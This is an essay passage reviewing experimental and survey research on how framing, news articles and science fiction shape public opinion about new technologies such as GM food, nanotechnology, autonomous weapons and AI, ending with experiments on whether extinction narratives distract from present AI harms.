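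*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 138 political framing experiments. Across these experiments, frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. Effects were also small under competitive framing, when participants saw opposing frames at the same time, as they would in most political debates.

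"Medium-sized" has a technical meaning here. Researchers use different questions and scales, so to compare their results a meta-analysis needs a common unit, the standardised effect size:

d = (average of the group that saw the frame − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. By a rough convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

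Suppose people rate their support for a new AI law from 0 to 100. Those who read nothing average 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and those who read a frightening article average 60. Dividing the 10-point difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.5, which is considered medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, the share of people above the midpoint rises from 50% to about 69%, enough to turn a tied vote into a landslide. A small effect of 0.2 would raise it to about 58%. Even with the medium effect, the two groups overlap a lot. A random person who read the article would be more supportive than a random person who didn't only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the article had no effect.

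On average, experiments do find framing effects large enough to matter to a campaigner, but mainly in what people say just after reading one side. Exposure to competing frames reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested opposing frames on urban growth and on a rally by an extremist group. They found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it.

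Changing minds is even harder in real campaigns. Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a bitterly contested Swiss referendum on immigration. According to *Framing Effects*, a short summary of the work, frames and party cues made voters hold more firmly to the party they already preferred, whichever side the message favored.

### Experiments on nanotechnology, modified food and climate policy

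Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, resembled AI in that commentators in the 2000s expected it to change everything and few members of the public claimed to know much about it. If frames work best on people without settled opinions, they should have worked well here. Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, ran an experiment within a national American survey and found that frames shifted emotions and opinions consistently, but not by especially large amounts.

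Druckman and his colleague Toby Bolsen then tested whether adding facts makes arguments about new technologies more persuasive. *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011) covers genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic tubes with possible uses in energy. Some participants read an argument for or against a technology alone, and others read the same argument with a factual finding attached. The added facts made the arguments only slightly more persuasive, if at all. Factual knowledge also influenced opinions no more than background factors such as values did.

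More worryingly, participants who had already formed a clear opinion interpreted later information in ways that supported it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The first story people hear about a technology may therefore influence them more than later ones, because it affects how they interpret the evidence that follows. This is a plausible worry about AI, although experiments follow people for a much shorter time than a technology takes to develop.

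Kahan, Braman and colleagues studied the effect of a message with no slant. Polls had shown that people who said they were familiar with nanotechnology liked it more, and many commentators inferred that the public would come to like it as people learned more about it. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the researchers tested this inference with 1,862 participants. One group received balanced information about risks and benefits, and the other received none.

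The information divided people by their values. Compared with similar people who had read nothing, participants who favoured individual freedom and traditional hierarchy were more likely to think the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed the risks, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility were less likely to think so. The team also found that individualistic and hierarchical people were much more likely to know about nanotechnology already, so their values probably explain why people familiar with it viewed it favourably in the polls.

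Averages can hide this effect. If a message moves half the audience up by 0.5 standard deviations and the other half down by the same amount, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who reports only the average will conclude that nothing happened. A government that sent every household a neutral leaflet to calm the argument over AI could leave the public more divided without changing the poll averages.

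Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath of ETH Zurich looked for such hidden effects and did not find them. For *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), they ran two experiments with a total of 1,675 Americans, according to Climate Home News. They compared the usual argument for cutting emissions, that it reduces the risks of climate change, with arguments that the same policies would help the economy, bring communities together or improve health. Vox (2016) reported that they measured willingness to support action in three ways, ranging from personal behaviour to public policy. The new arguments made no consistent or statistically significant difference, even among climate sceptics. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep talking about climate risk.

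Other researchers have found more evidence that reframing can help. An earlier experiment found that stressing public health made people feel hopeful, a reaction consistent with support for climate policy. Later work suggests that such arguments can succeed when the audience considers the substitute issue important and fail when it doesn't. Still, Bernauer and McGrath's result gives reason to doubt that presenting AI safety rules as a jobs programme would win over the public.

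How far the climate result applies to AI depends on how settled opinion about AI has become. By 2016, Americans had been arguing about climate change for 25 years, and most had heard the main arguments many times. But a subject's newness does not guarantee that framing will have a large effect. Cobb found only modest effects on a subject that most people had barely heard of.

### Did "Frankenfood" make Europe's laws?

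Genetically modified (GM) food is the obvious example for anyone who thinks a hostile story can stop a technology. In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, objected to the American government's light rules for GM crops and called the products "Frankenfood". The word alluded to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which a scientist makes something he cannot control. British newspapers adopted the word, and by early 1999 several were campaigning against "Frankenstein foods".

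European law became much stricter over the same years. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004, and by then it had passed laws that made companies label GM ingredients and trace them through the supply chain. In 2015 it allowed member states to ban the growing of GM crops it had approved, and more than half did.

The dates fit the story less well on closer inspection. In 1990, two years before Lewis's letter, the European Community passed its first law on releasing modified organisms, and it required special approval for them. British shoppers were also willing to buy GM food at first. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold a purée of modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. The biggest problem for the story is that Americans had the word "Frankenfood" first, yet their government kept the permissive rules that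 Lewis had complained about.

The crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", explains the timing better. In March 1996 British ministers announced that eating infected beef had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, after officials had insisted for years that beef was safe. That autumn the first shipments of American GM soya reached Europe, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. People who had just learned not to trust official advice about beef had little reason to trust it about soya. But BSE can't be the whole explanation, because opposition was also fierce in countries that had barely seen the disease. In April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering, more than four years before Austria found its first infected cow.

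Retailers mattered too. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the large supermarkets followed in 1999. Shoppers could not see or taste any benefit from modified soya, so a supermarket gained little by defending it and could lose customers to a rival that had dropped it. Once the big chains had withdrawn it, strict labelling laws cost them very little. Framing may still have had an effect, because the supermarkets were partly reacting to headlines and campaigners.

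Trade was another factor. The companies and farmers with most to gain from GM exports to Europe were largely American, while European farmers lost little if the law kept those exports out. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and its panel ruled in 2006 that the European Union had unduly delayed approvals. European interests also help to explain a large gap in the rules. Livestock farmers depended on imported soya, so Europe kept importing huge quantities of GM soya as animal feed and did not require labels on meat and milk from animals fed on it. Lawmakers motivated only by fear of "Frankenfood" would probably not have left that gap.

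The same word therefore accompanied opposite laws on the two sides of the Atlantic, so the frame alone was not enough to produce restriction. It may still have contributed in Europe by giving a memorable name to distrust that BSE had deepened and by making supermarkets nervous. The size of that contribution will remain a matter of judgement, because we can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without the word.

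### What happens when people read about AI?

Early framing experiments on AI used very short messages. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans one sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and gave others one saying that it brings many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the positive sentence, 55% among those who read the negative one, and 58% among those who read neither. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

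In 2025 the journal *Science Communication* published an experiment with much longer texts. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel chosen to resemble the population. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 then went straight to the questions. A second group of 829 first read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, such as better diagnoses, more efficient work and lessons suited to each pupil. A third group of 877 read a 405-word article on AI's risks in the same areas of life, including the risk that students might never learn to write.

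All the questions used seven-point scales. The table gives the difference from the control group in scale points.

| Outcome | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
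| Importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Belief that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | no significant change | +0.31 |
| Trust that science solves problems rather than creating new ones | no significant change | −0.22 |

(The article prints identical figures for the second and third outcomes, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

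These effects are in raw points, so they can't yet be compared with the meta-analysis. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, which is plausible for a seven-point scale, the risk article's largest effect would be a d of about 0.5, the medium size one would expect from political framing experiments. Its effect on support for regulation would be only about 0.14, which is small even for the field.

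The risk article had at least twice the effect of the benefits article on each of the first three outcomes. The researchers had expected the benefits article to weaken support for regulation, but it didn't. People can apparently become more hopeful about AI and still want the government to supervise it. Because each article combined many considerations, the experiment can't show which of them caused the effects. It also provides little evidence about warnings of extinction, since its warnings mostly concerned errors, surveillance and everyday life. The design is also flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

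A second team also found that framing changed people's beliefs more than their support for policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI's effect on the environment or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, a text about energy use and emissions lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, while one about energy savings raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies rose by only 5 points after the negative text. That increase was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but would narrowly have missed significance on the more common two-sided test.

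The positive text had a much larger effect on one policy, raising support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. That text was about saving energy in buildings, so it was in effect an argument for the subsidy. People seem to change their minds most about the specific thing they have just read about, and less about a law when they have to work out the connection themselves. The negative text also lowered participants' stated intention to use AI by 9 points, though nobody checked whether they used it less afterwards.

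It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Druckman had earlier found that a frame lost its power when it came from a source people did not trust, and scientists and journalists may both have been credible enough to avoid this. Brodeur and colleagues also found that participants who had read any of the texts rated themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing, apparently because a few paragraphs had shown them how much they didn't know.

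### Why the world differs from the laboratory

Participants in an experiment have to read the article they are given, but outside one, people can skip it, and many never see it. If the risk article in the 2024 experiment reached one in five Americans and had the same effect on them as on the participants, the average change across the population would be 0.16 points instead of 0.80. Many of the people it reached would probably be worried about AI already.

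Readers also hear from the other side and talk to each other. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), an experiment on campaign finance, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found that the framing effect disappeared when people talked with others who had read a different frame. Even without such conversations, it was gone ten days later. In *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found that some framing effects lasted two weeks, especially among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. The effects of advertising on a real electorate also seem to fade quickly. When a candidate for governor of Texas let political scientists randomise the timing and place of his television advertisements in 2006, the advertisements had a strong but short-lived effect on voters' preferences.

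Decay matters less when a message is repeated, so a single experiment may understate the effect of years of coverage. Suppose each story moves opinion by one point and half of the remaining effect fades each week. After two months, almost nothing is left of one story's effect. But if a similar story appears every week, the effects add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which approaches 2 points and stays there while the stories continue. This model is generous because it assumes that the twentieth story works as well as the first, which Chong and Druckman's results on repetition give some reason to doubt, and that nobody is telling the opposite story just as often.

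Earlier exposure can also hide an effect. Most people in the control group of an AI experiment have heard about rogue machines and lost jobs for years. If those stories have already changed participants' opinions, one more article will add little, and the experimenter will record a weak frame even though it had most of its effect before the experiment began. The problem should be worst for the most familiar stories, so a small effect for an extinction message could mean either that people don't believe it or that they absorbed it long ago. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by studying subjects on which people have hardly formed opinions, but that describes AI less and less.

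Finally, surveys of individuals can miss effects that pass through organisations. A British supermarket selling food with genetically modified soya in 1999 had to worry about the few customers who might shop elsewhere, rather than what the average shopper thought. If one customer in twenty was ready to leave, dropping a cheap ingredient was the safer choice. An experiment that measured those shoppers' average attitude might have found an effect size too small to notice.

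## Does science fiction change what people think of dangerous machines?

Most people saw dangerous machines in films long before they read about AI in a newspaper. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, and in *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. If a single article can shift opinion a little, decades of such films might have shifted it a lot. An essay from the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on American policy for autonomous weapons. He wonders whether we would fear lethal machines at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films.

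Few researchers have tested whether science fiction changes what people think of dangerous machines. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, observe that scholars have catalogued stories about intelligent machines but know relatively little about whether those stories influence the public.

### How a story persuades

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, sets out the standard theory of how a story can change opinions without containing an argument. People absorbed in a story give it their attention, emotion and mental imagery. This leaves them little capacity to argue with it, and stopping to object would spoil the experience. The events also come to feel a little like their own memories, and they give more weight to the beliefs of characters they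 like.

In Green and Brock's experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The students who reported being most absorbed were the most likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. When asked to circle anything that rang false, the more absorbed readers circled less. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference, so knowing that Skynet is invented may not do much to stop it influencing a viewer's beliefs. However, Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of assigning it at random, and students who already feared psychiatric patients may simply have found the story more gripping.

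Science fiction may also be less persuasive than realistic stories. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes research in which people used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from a story with an everyday setting. People may find it easier to separate facts about a strange world from facts about their own.

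Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled the experiments on narrative persuasion in a 2016 meta-analysis. They reported correlations (r) between exposure to a story and agreement with it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the exposed and unexposed groups are the same size, the formula d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) converts a correlation into the standardised effect size (d) used for framing experiments.

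| Outcome | Number of studies | Participants | r | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

These effects are small to medium. If half the public starts above the midpoint of a scale, an effect of 0.39 raises that share to about 65%. The figure for behaviour is the largest but also the least reliable, because it comes from only five studies. It is also in tension with Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that political frames hardly affect behaviour. The experiments compared people who had seen a story with people who had not, so they don't show that a story persuades better than a plain argument for the same conclusion.

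### Does the name "killer robots" frighten people?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They are a good test of science fiction's influence because governments are debating them and nearly everyone knows the fictional version. In 2013 a group of activist organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty banning these weapons. Critics accused it of scaremongering. Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch, a leading member, was using scare tactics to simplify a complicated subject.

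The political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out that the accusation makes sense only if the name makes people more afraid. That year she tested this in a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans. In one question, half of them read dry military language about autonomous weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". Another question asked about the campaign for a ban, either under its own name or as a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons in either case, and nearly 40% of the whole sample strongly opposed them.

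About 500 people read each version, so the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly six percentage points. The test could have missed a small effect, but not one big enough to explain why most people were opposed. Both versions also told respondents that a machine would decide whom to kill, which may be frightening enough that the name adds little.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether the films themselves affect opinion, in an article for *International Studies Quarterly* (2018). As they explain on the political science site Good Authority, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If memories of the films made people more hostile to the weapons, the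 first half should have been more opposed.

Overall, opposition to autonomous weapons was no higher when the film questions came first, and the "killer robots" label again had no effect. (The article seems to use the same survey as Carpenter's earlier test, so the two results on the label should count as one.) But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and the difference was larger when the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this a strong effect, though they found it only among the most devoted fans.

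The question-order finding is better evidence of cause and effect than the finding that fans are more opposed, because the order of the questions was random. Nobody assigned people to watch films for years, so fans' greater opposition may have nothing to do with what they watched. If fans became more hostile after a reminder of the films, the reminder probably caused the change. But the number of fans limits this evidence. If one respondent in ten was a devoted fan, the comparison would involve about 50 fans who were reminded and 50 who weren't, and the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points. Only a large effect could be detected reliably, and chance could easily produce a result that looked like one.

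Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill, which suggests that they feared the weapons themselves rather than the Terminator. This evidence is also limited, because people often don't know where their ideas came from. Earlier exposure is a problem here too, since both halves of the sample had grown up with the films.

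Young and Carpenter joke that such films may influence fans like themselves. If so, people who write about AI policy, many of whom are also fans, may overestimate how much the films influence everyone else. A film could still matter by influencing a few powerful people. Some claim that *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, influenced Ronald Reagan.

### How the campaign and the press used science fiction

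For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and observed its main events. Many scholars had claimed that popular culture and world politics are connected, but few had investigated the connection empirically.

In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post from the same project, she writes that journalists and independent bloggers, rather than the campaign's own organisations, did most of the science-fiction framing. Her conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the name mainly to attract the media, and she thought it had worked. The name may therefore have increased coverage of the weapons without changing opinions of them. A survey experiment can't detect an effect on coverage, because it shows every participant the question.

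### Carpenter and Horowitz on the wording of the question

Other parts of a survey question can change people's answers even if the label does not. The Martens Clause of the 1899 Hague Convention appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons might violate this clause, and Carpenter's 2013 survey seemed to support that argument. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that she found opposition across the political spectrum, strongest on the far right and far left. Opposition was also concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, which one would not expect if ignorance and films were producing it.

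Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, then asked a version of her question. Some respondents simply gave their opinion, and of these 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and the rest were unsure. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, which increased support. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

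Carpenter objected that he had asked leading questions. His scenarios gave respondents reasons to like the weapons, but none described the machines malfunctioning or slaughtering civilians. She also thought he had measured the wrong thing, because the clause concerns what people think is moral and he had asked them to consider mainly what was useful. She compared this to asking people about torture by describing a bomb that is about to go off. She preferred to ask a neutral question and then invite people to explain their answers.

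In his reply, Horowitz denied that he had claimed to measure the public conscience. Carpenter had already shown that people disliked the weapons, so he chose favourable descriptions to see whether good arguments would change their minds, though some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He also doubted that any question could be neutral. Someone who dislikes all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones, and many people have never thought about the subject, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion. In a real debate, politicians would give people reasons, as he had.

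Both arguments are sound because the two researchers asked different questions. Carpenter's survey is the better guide to what people thought in 2013, while Horowitz's better shows how a government could win them over. But Carpenter's criticism does weaken his evidence about which way a debate would move opinion, because a real opponent would describe the civilian deaths he left out.

Later research supports the idea that context matters. An experiment with a large American sample found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than systems controlled by humans. It found only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more opposed. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* adds that most of the experiments used American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated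 approval. In all this work, people respond much more to claims about what a weapon does, such as whom it protects and how often it errs, than to its name. This suggests that the public doesn't judge these machines mainly by their resemblance to the ones in films.

### Science-fiction viewers are more favourable to AI

University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) describes a March 2020 survey of a representative sample of 1,900 Americans by Paul Brewer and his colleagues. Among frequent viewers of science fiction, 67% wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of people who did not watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to think that AI would do more good than harm. If frightening films made people afraid of AI, we would expect frequent viewers to be more afraid than other people, not less.

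The same survey found that 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, against 51% of those who didn't, which is also a 12-point gap. The simplest explanation for both gaps is that some people enjoy new technology. They buy gadgets, watch films about spaceships and favour AI research, and none of these has to cause the others. So we can't conclude from the survey that *The Terminator* makes people like AI, either.

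A correlation between viewing and opinion can arise in at least three ways. Films may change opinions, opinions may lead people to choose certain films, or something else, such as age or an interest in computers, may influence both. Researchers can adjust only for the traits they have measured. The direction of the correlation also varies with the subject. Fans were more favourable to AI in Brewer's survey and more hostile to autonomous weapons in Young and Carpenter's. Films could explain both results, but so could the traits that lead people to become fans.

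In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about how often they watched science fiction, how immersed they felt in it and how closely they followed news about science and technology. The researchers also measured support, on a scale from 0 to 4, for two technologies that do not exist yet: uploading a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, which means making another planet habitable for people. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and total viewing time.

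People who watched more often were more supportive of both technologies. Each step up a four-step scale of viewing, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. For terraforming, immersion accounted for nearly all of the relationship in the statistical model, as the theory of transportation would predict. The support for mind uploading is surprising, because several episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* present it as a means of imprisonment or torture. The researchers suggest that even a menacing story can make a technology vivid enough to be exciting.

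The evidence for immersion has a problem, however, because the researchers gave a score of zero to everyone who rarely or never watched science fiction, so the measure partly reflects how much people watched. Following science news was also more closely related to support than viewing was, at about 0.4 points a step for each technology. This is again what one would expect if enthusiasm for technology influenced both what people read and what they supported. The researchers acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the viewing or the opinions came first. They think it implausible that many people chose their films because of strong views on mind uploading. They are probably right, but a general enthusiasm for technology would be enough to link viewing with support.

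### What happens when researchers choose the film

Assigning films at random avoids this problem. Appel and colleagues showed students one of two little-known films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who meet a man building a time machine. The researchers excluded people who already knew one of the films or missed the second part of the study. The remaining 56 participants found the two films equally absorbing.

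Students who watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, scoring about one point higher on a five-point scale. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use one, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Both results were almost the same when the students answered again about two weeks later.

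Appel and colleagues stress an indirect effect, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of robots, that made robots fit better with their view of themselves, and the better fit made them more willing to use one. Random assignment supports a causal claim only for the first step. The last step is also close to circular, since it links agreeing that care robots are "in line with my principles" with being able to imagine using one. The better-supported finding is that a film taught people what a technology might be like without persuading them to want it. The researchers suggest that a clearer picture may also have put some people off.

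Appel and colleagues accept that a story about human arrogance and dangerous inventions might have had a more negative effect than *Robot and Frank*, which is a gentle film. The best experiments on darker fiction concern governments rather than machines. The political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three of them for *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). In the first, some participants read passages and watched scenes from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two series in which young people rebel against a cruel regime, while a control group saw no fiction. Those shown the dystopian fiction were about eight percentage points more likely to say that radical acts such as violent protest or armed rebellion could be justified.

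The excitement of watching violence does not seem to explain the effect. In their second experiment, Jones and Paris added a group that watched equally violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* action films, and these scenes had no such effect. In the third, some participants saw news reports of real protesters in Thailand facing tear gas and water cannon. These reports had little effect, while the fictional rebellion again made people readier to justify radical action. Jones and Paris found no support for the common belief that dystopian fiction makes people trust politics less or feel more helpless.

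These experiments show that fiction can change what people think, but the change may be narrow and hard to predict. *The Hunger Games* made its audience more sympathetic to what its heroine does, but not more cynical about government in general. A film about rogue AI might similarly do more to make sabotage seem heroic than to make people think rogue AI is likely. Neither team tested such a film, so this is only a guess, but it is a reason for experimenters to ask about more than fear.

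### Shared images and easy dismissals

Films give people a common set of images, whether or not they change opinions. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed just over 1,000 people chosen to represent the British population. They described eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening, and asked whether people had heard of them and how they felt about them. The hopeful stories were about long life, ease, gratification and security through power. Their frightening counterparts were, in the same order, losing one's humanity, becoming obsolete, growing apart from other people, and an uprising by the machines.

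British respondents were most familiar with stories about automation and jobs, followed by the idea of AI becoming more powerful than humans, as in *The Terminator*. Only one of the eight stories, in which AI makes everyday life easier, caused more excitement than concern. Even some of the hopeful stories worried respondents, which is difficult to attribute to Hollywood's villains. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey did not establish where people had learned these stories or what they would have thought without them.

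Interviews give a better idea of how people use science fiction. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People pick up science fiction plots from jokes, pictures and conversation, so counting the films someone has watched is a poor measure of exposure.

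About a third of the students used a film title as shorthand. Asked to imagine a terrible future, one answered that it would be like *The Matrix*, and expected the interviewer to understand. In the same interviews, the students found good futures much harder to describe. They had few stories to borrow and mostly imagined robots doing the dishes or a house that obeyed spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap and worry that people can't work towards a future they can't picture. However, the interviewers did ask for a bad future, which encourages people to think of dystopian films, and 60 students in one city can't represent a country.

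Most of the 60 students believed science fiction exaggerated real problems, and put anything resembling its plots a century or two away. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. After ChatGPT appeared, the students relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films excessively negative.

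This last reaction is a problem for anyone trying to warn of a serious danger. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like film plots, although they infer this from their interviews and did not measure it. Someone who answers "that is *Terminator*" may also be rejecting a different claim from the one the speaker made. Skynet hates humanity and sends armed metal skeletons, whereas MIRI warns about software that could destroy people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

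The phrase "killer robots" may not often make the public see the subject as ridiculous. Carpenter designed her label test partly to check for this, and the phrase made people neither more frightened nor more dismissive. Jokes about science fiction probably do more damage in meetings. Carpenter noticed that people in the weapons debate used them to soften arguments and to show that they belonged to the same group. This can keep a discussion friendly, but a delegate who has come to argue for a ban then has to laugh along before anyone will discuss the treaty.

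## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. The critics who popularized it in 2023 seldom explained which limited resource they thought the two topics compete for. It could be people's capacity for worry, space in the news or research money, and these may behave quite differently. For example, extinction stories could fill the front pages without making any reader less worried about biased hiring software or shifting any research money.

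### Do people have a limited supply of worry?

Talk of extinction could draw concern away from present harms if people have a "finite pool of worry", a hypothesis in psychology that people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. The Covid-19 pandemic offered a natural test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at about the same time. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) followed six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

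Other evidence from the pandemic is mixed. Among 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020, concern about climate change hardly fell. On Twitter, however, posts about climate change expressed less fear and anger as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose.

The comparison with AI is loose because a virus and a warming climate are separate threats, whereas extinction and biased software are both concerns about the same technology. Some psychologists think worry can also spread from one subject to another. That seems more likely when the subjects are closely related, so people who hear that AI might kill everyone could become more suspicious of the AI that screens their job applications.

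### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The most direct test is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. Study 2 followed on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

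Each experiment had four groups. The first read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's present harms, the third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content rather than tone.

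Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they judged how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this "capability" question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how serious it was. So in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

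The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and 0.00 means a value that rounds to zero.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
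| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

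As intended, the headlines strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimated effects on ratings of present harms were also positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero after adjustment. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's risks, those ratings should have fallen.

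In Study 3, participants also rated present harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms. That conclusion is less certain than the ratings, because people can think a house fire much less likely than a leaking tap and still worry more about the fire. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is odd if one outcome is the end of humanity, but a scale that stops at ten leaves little room to express the difference.

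### How much distraction could the experiments have missed?

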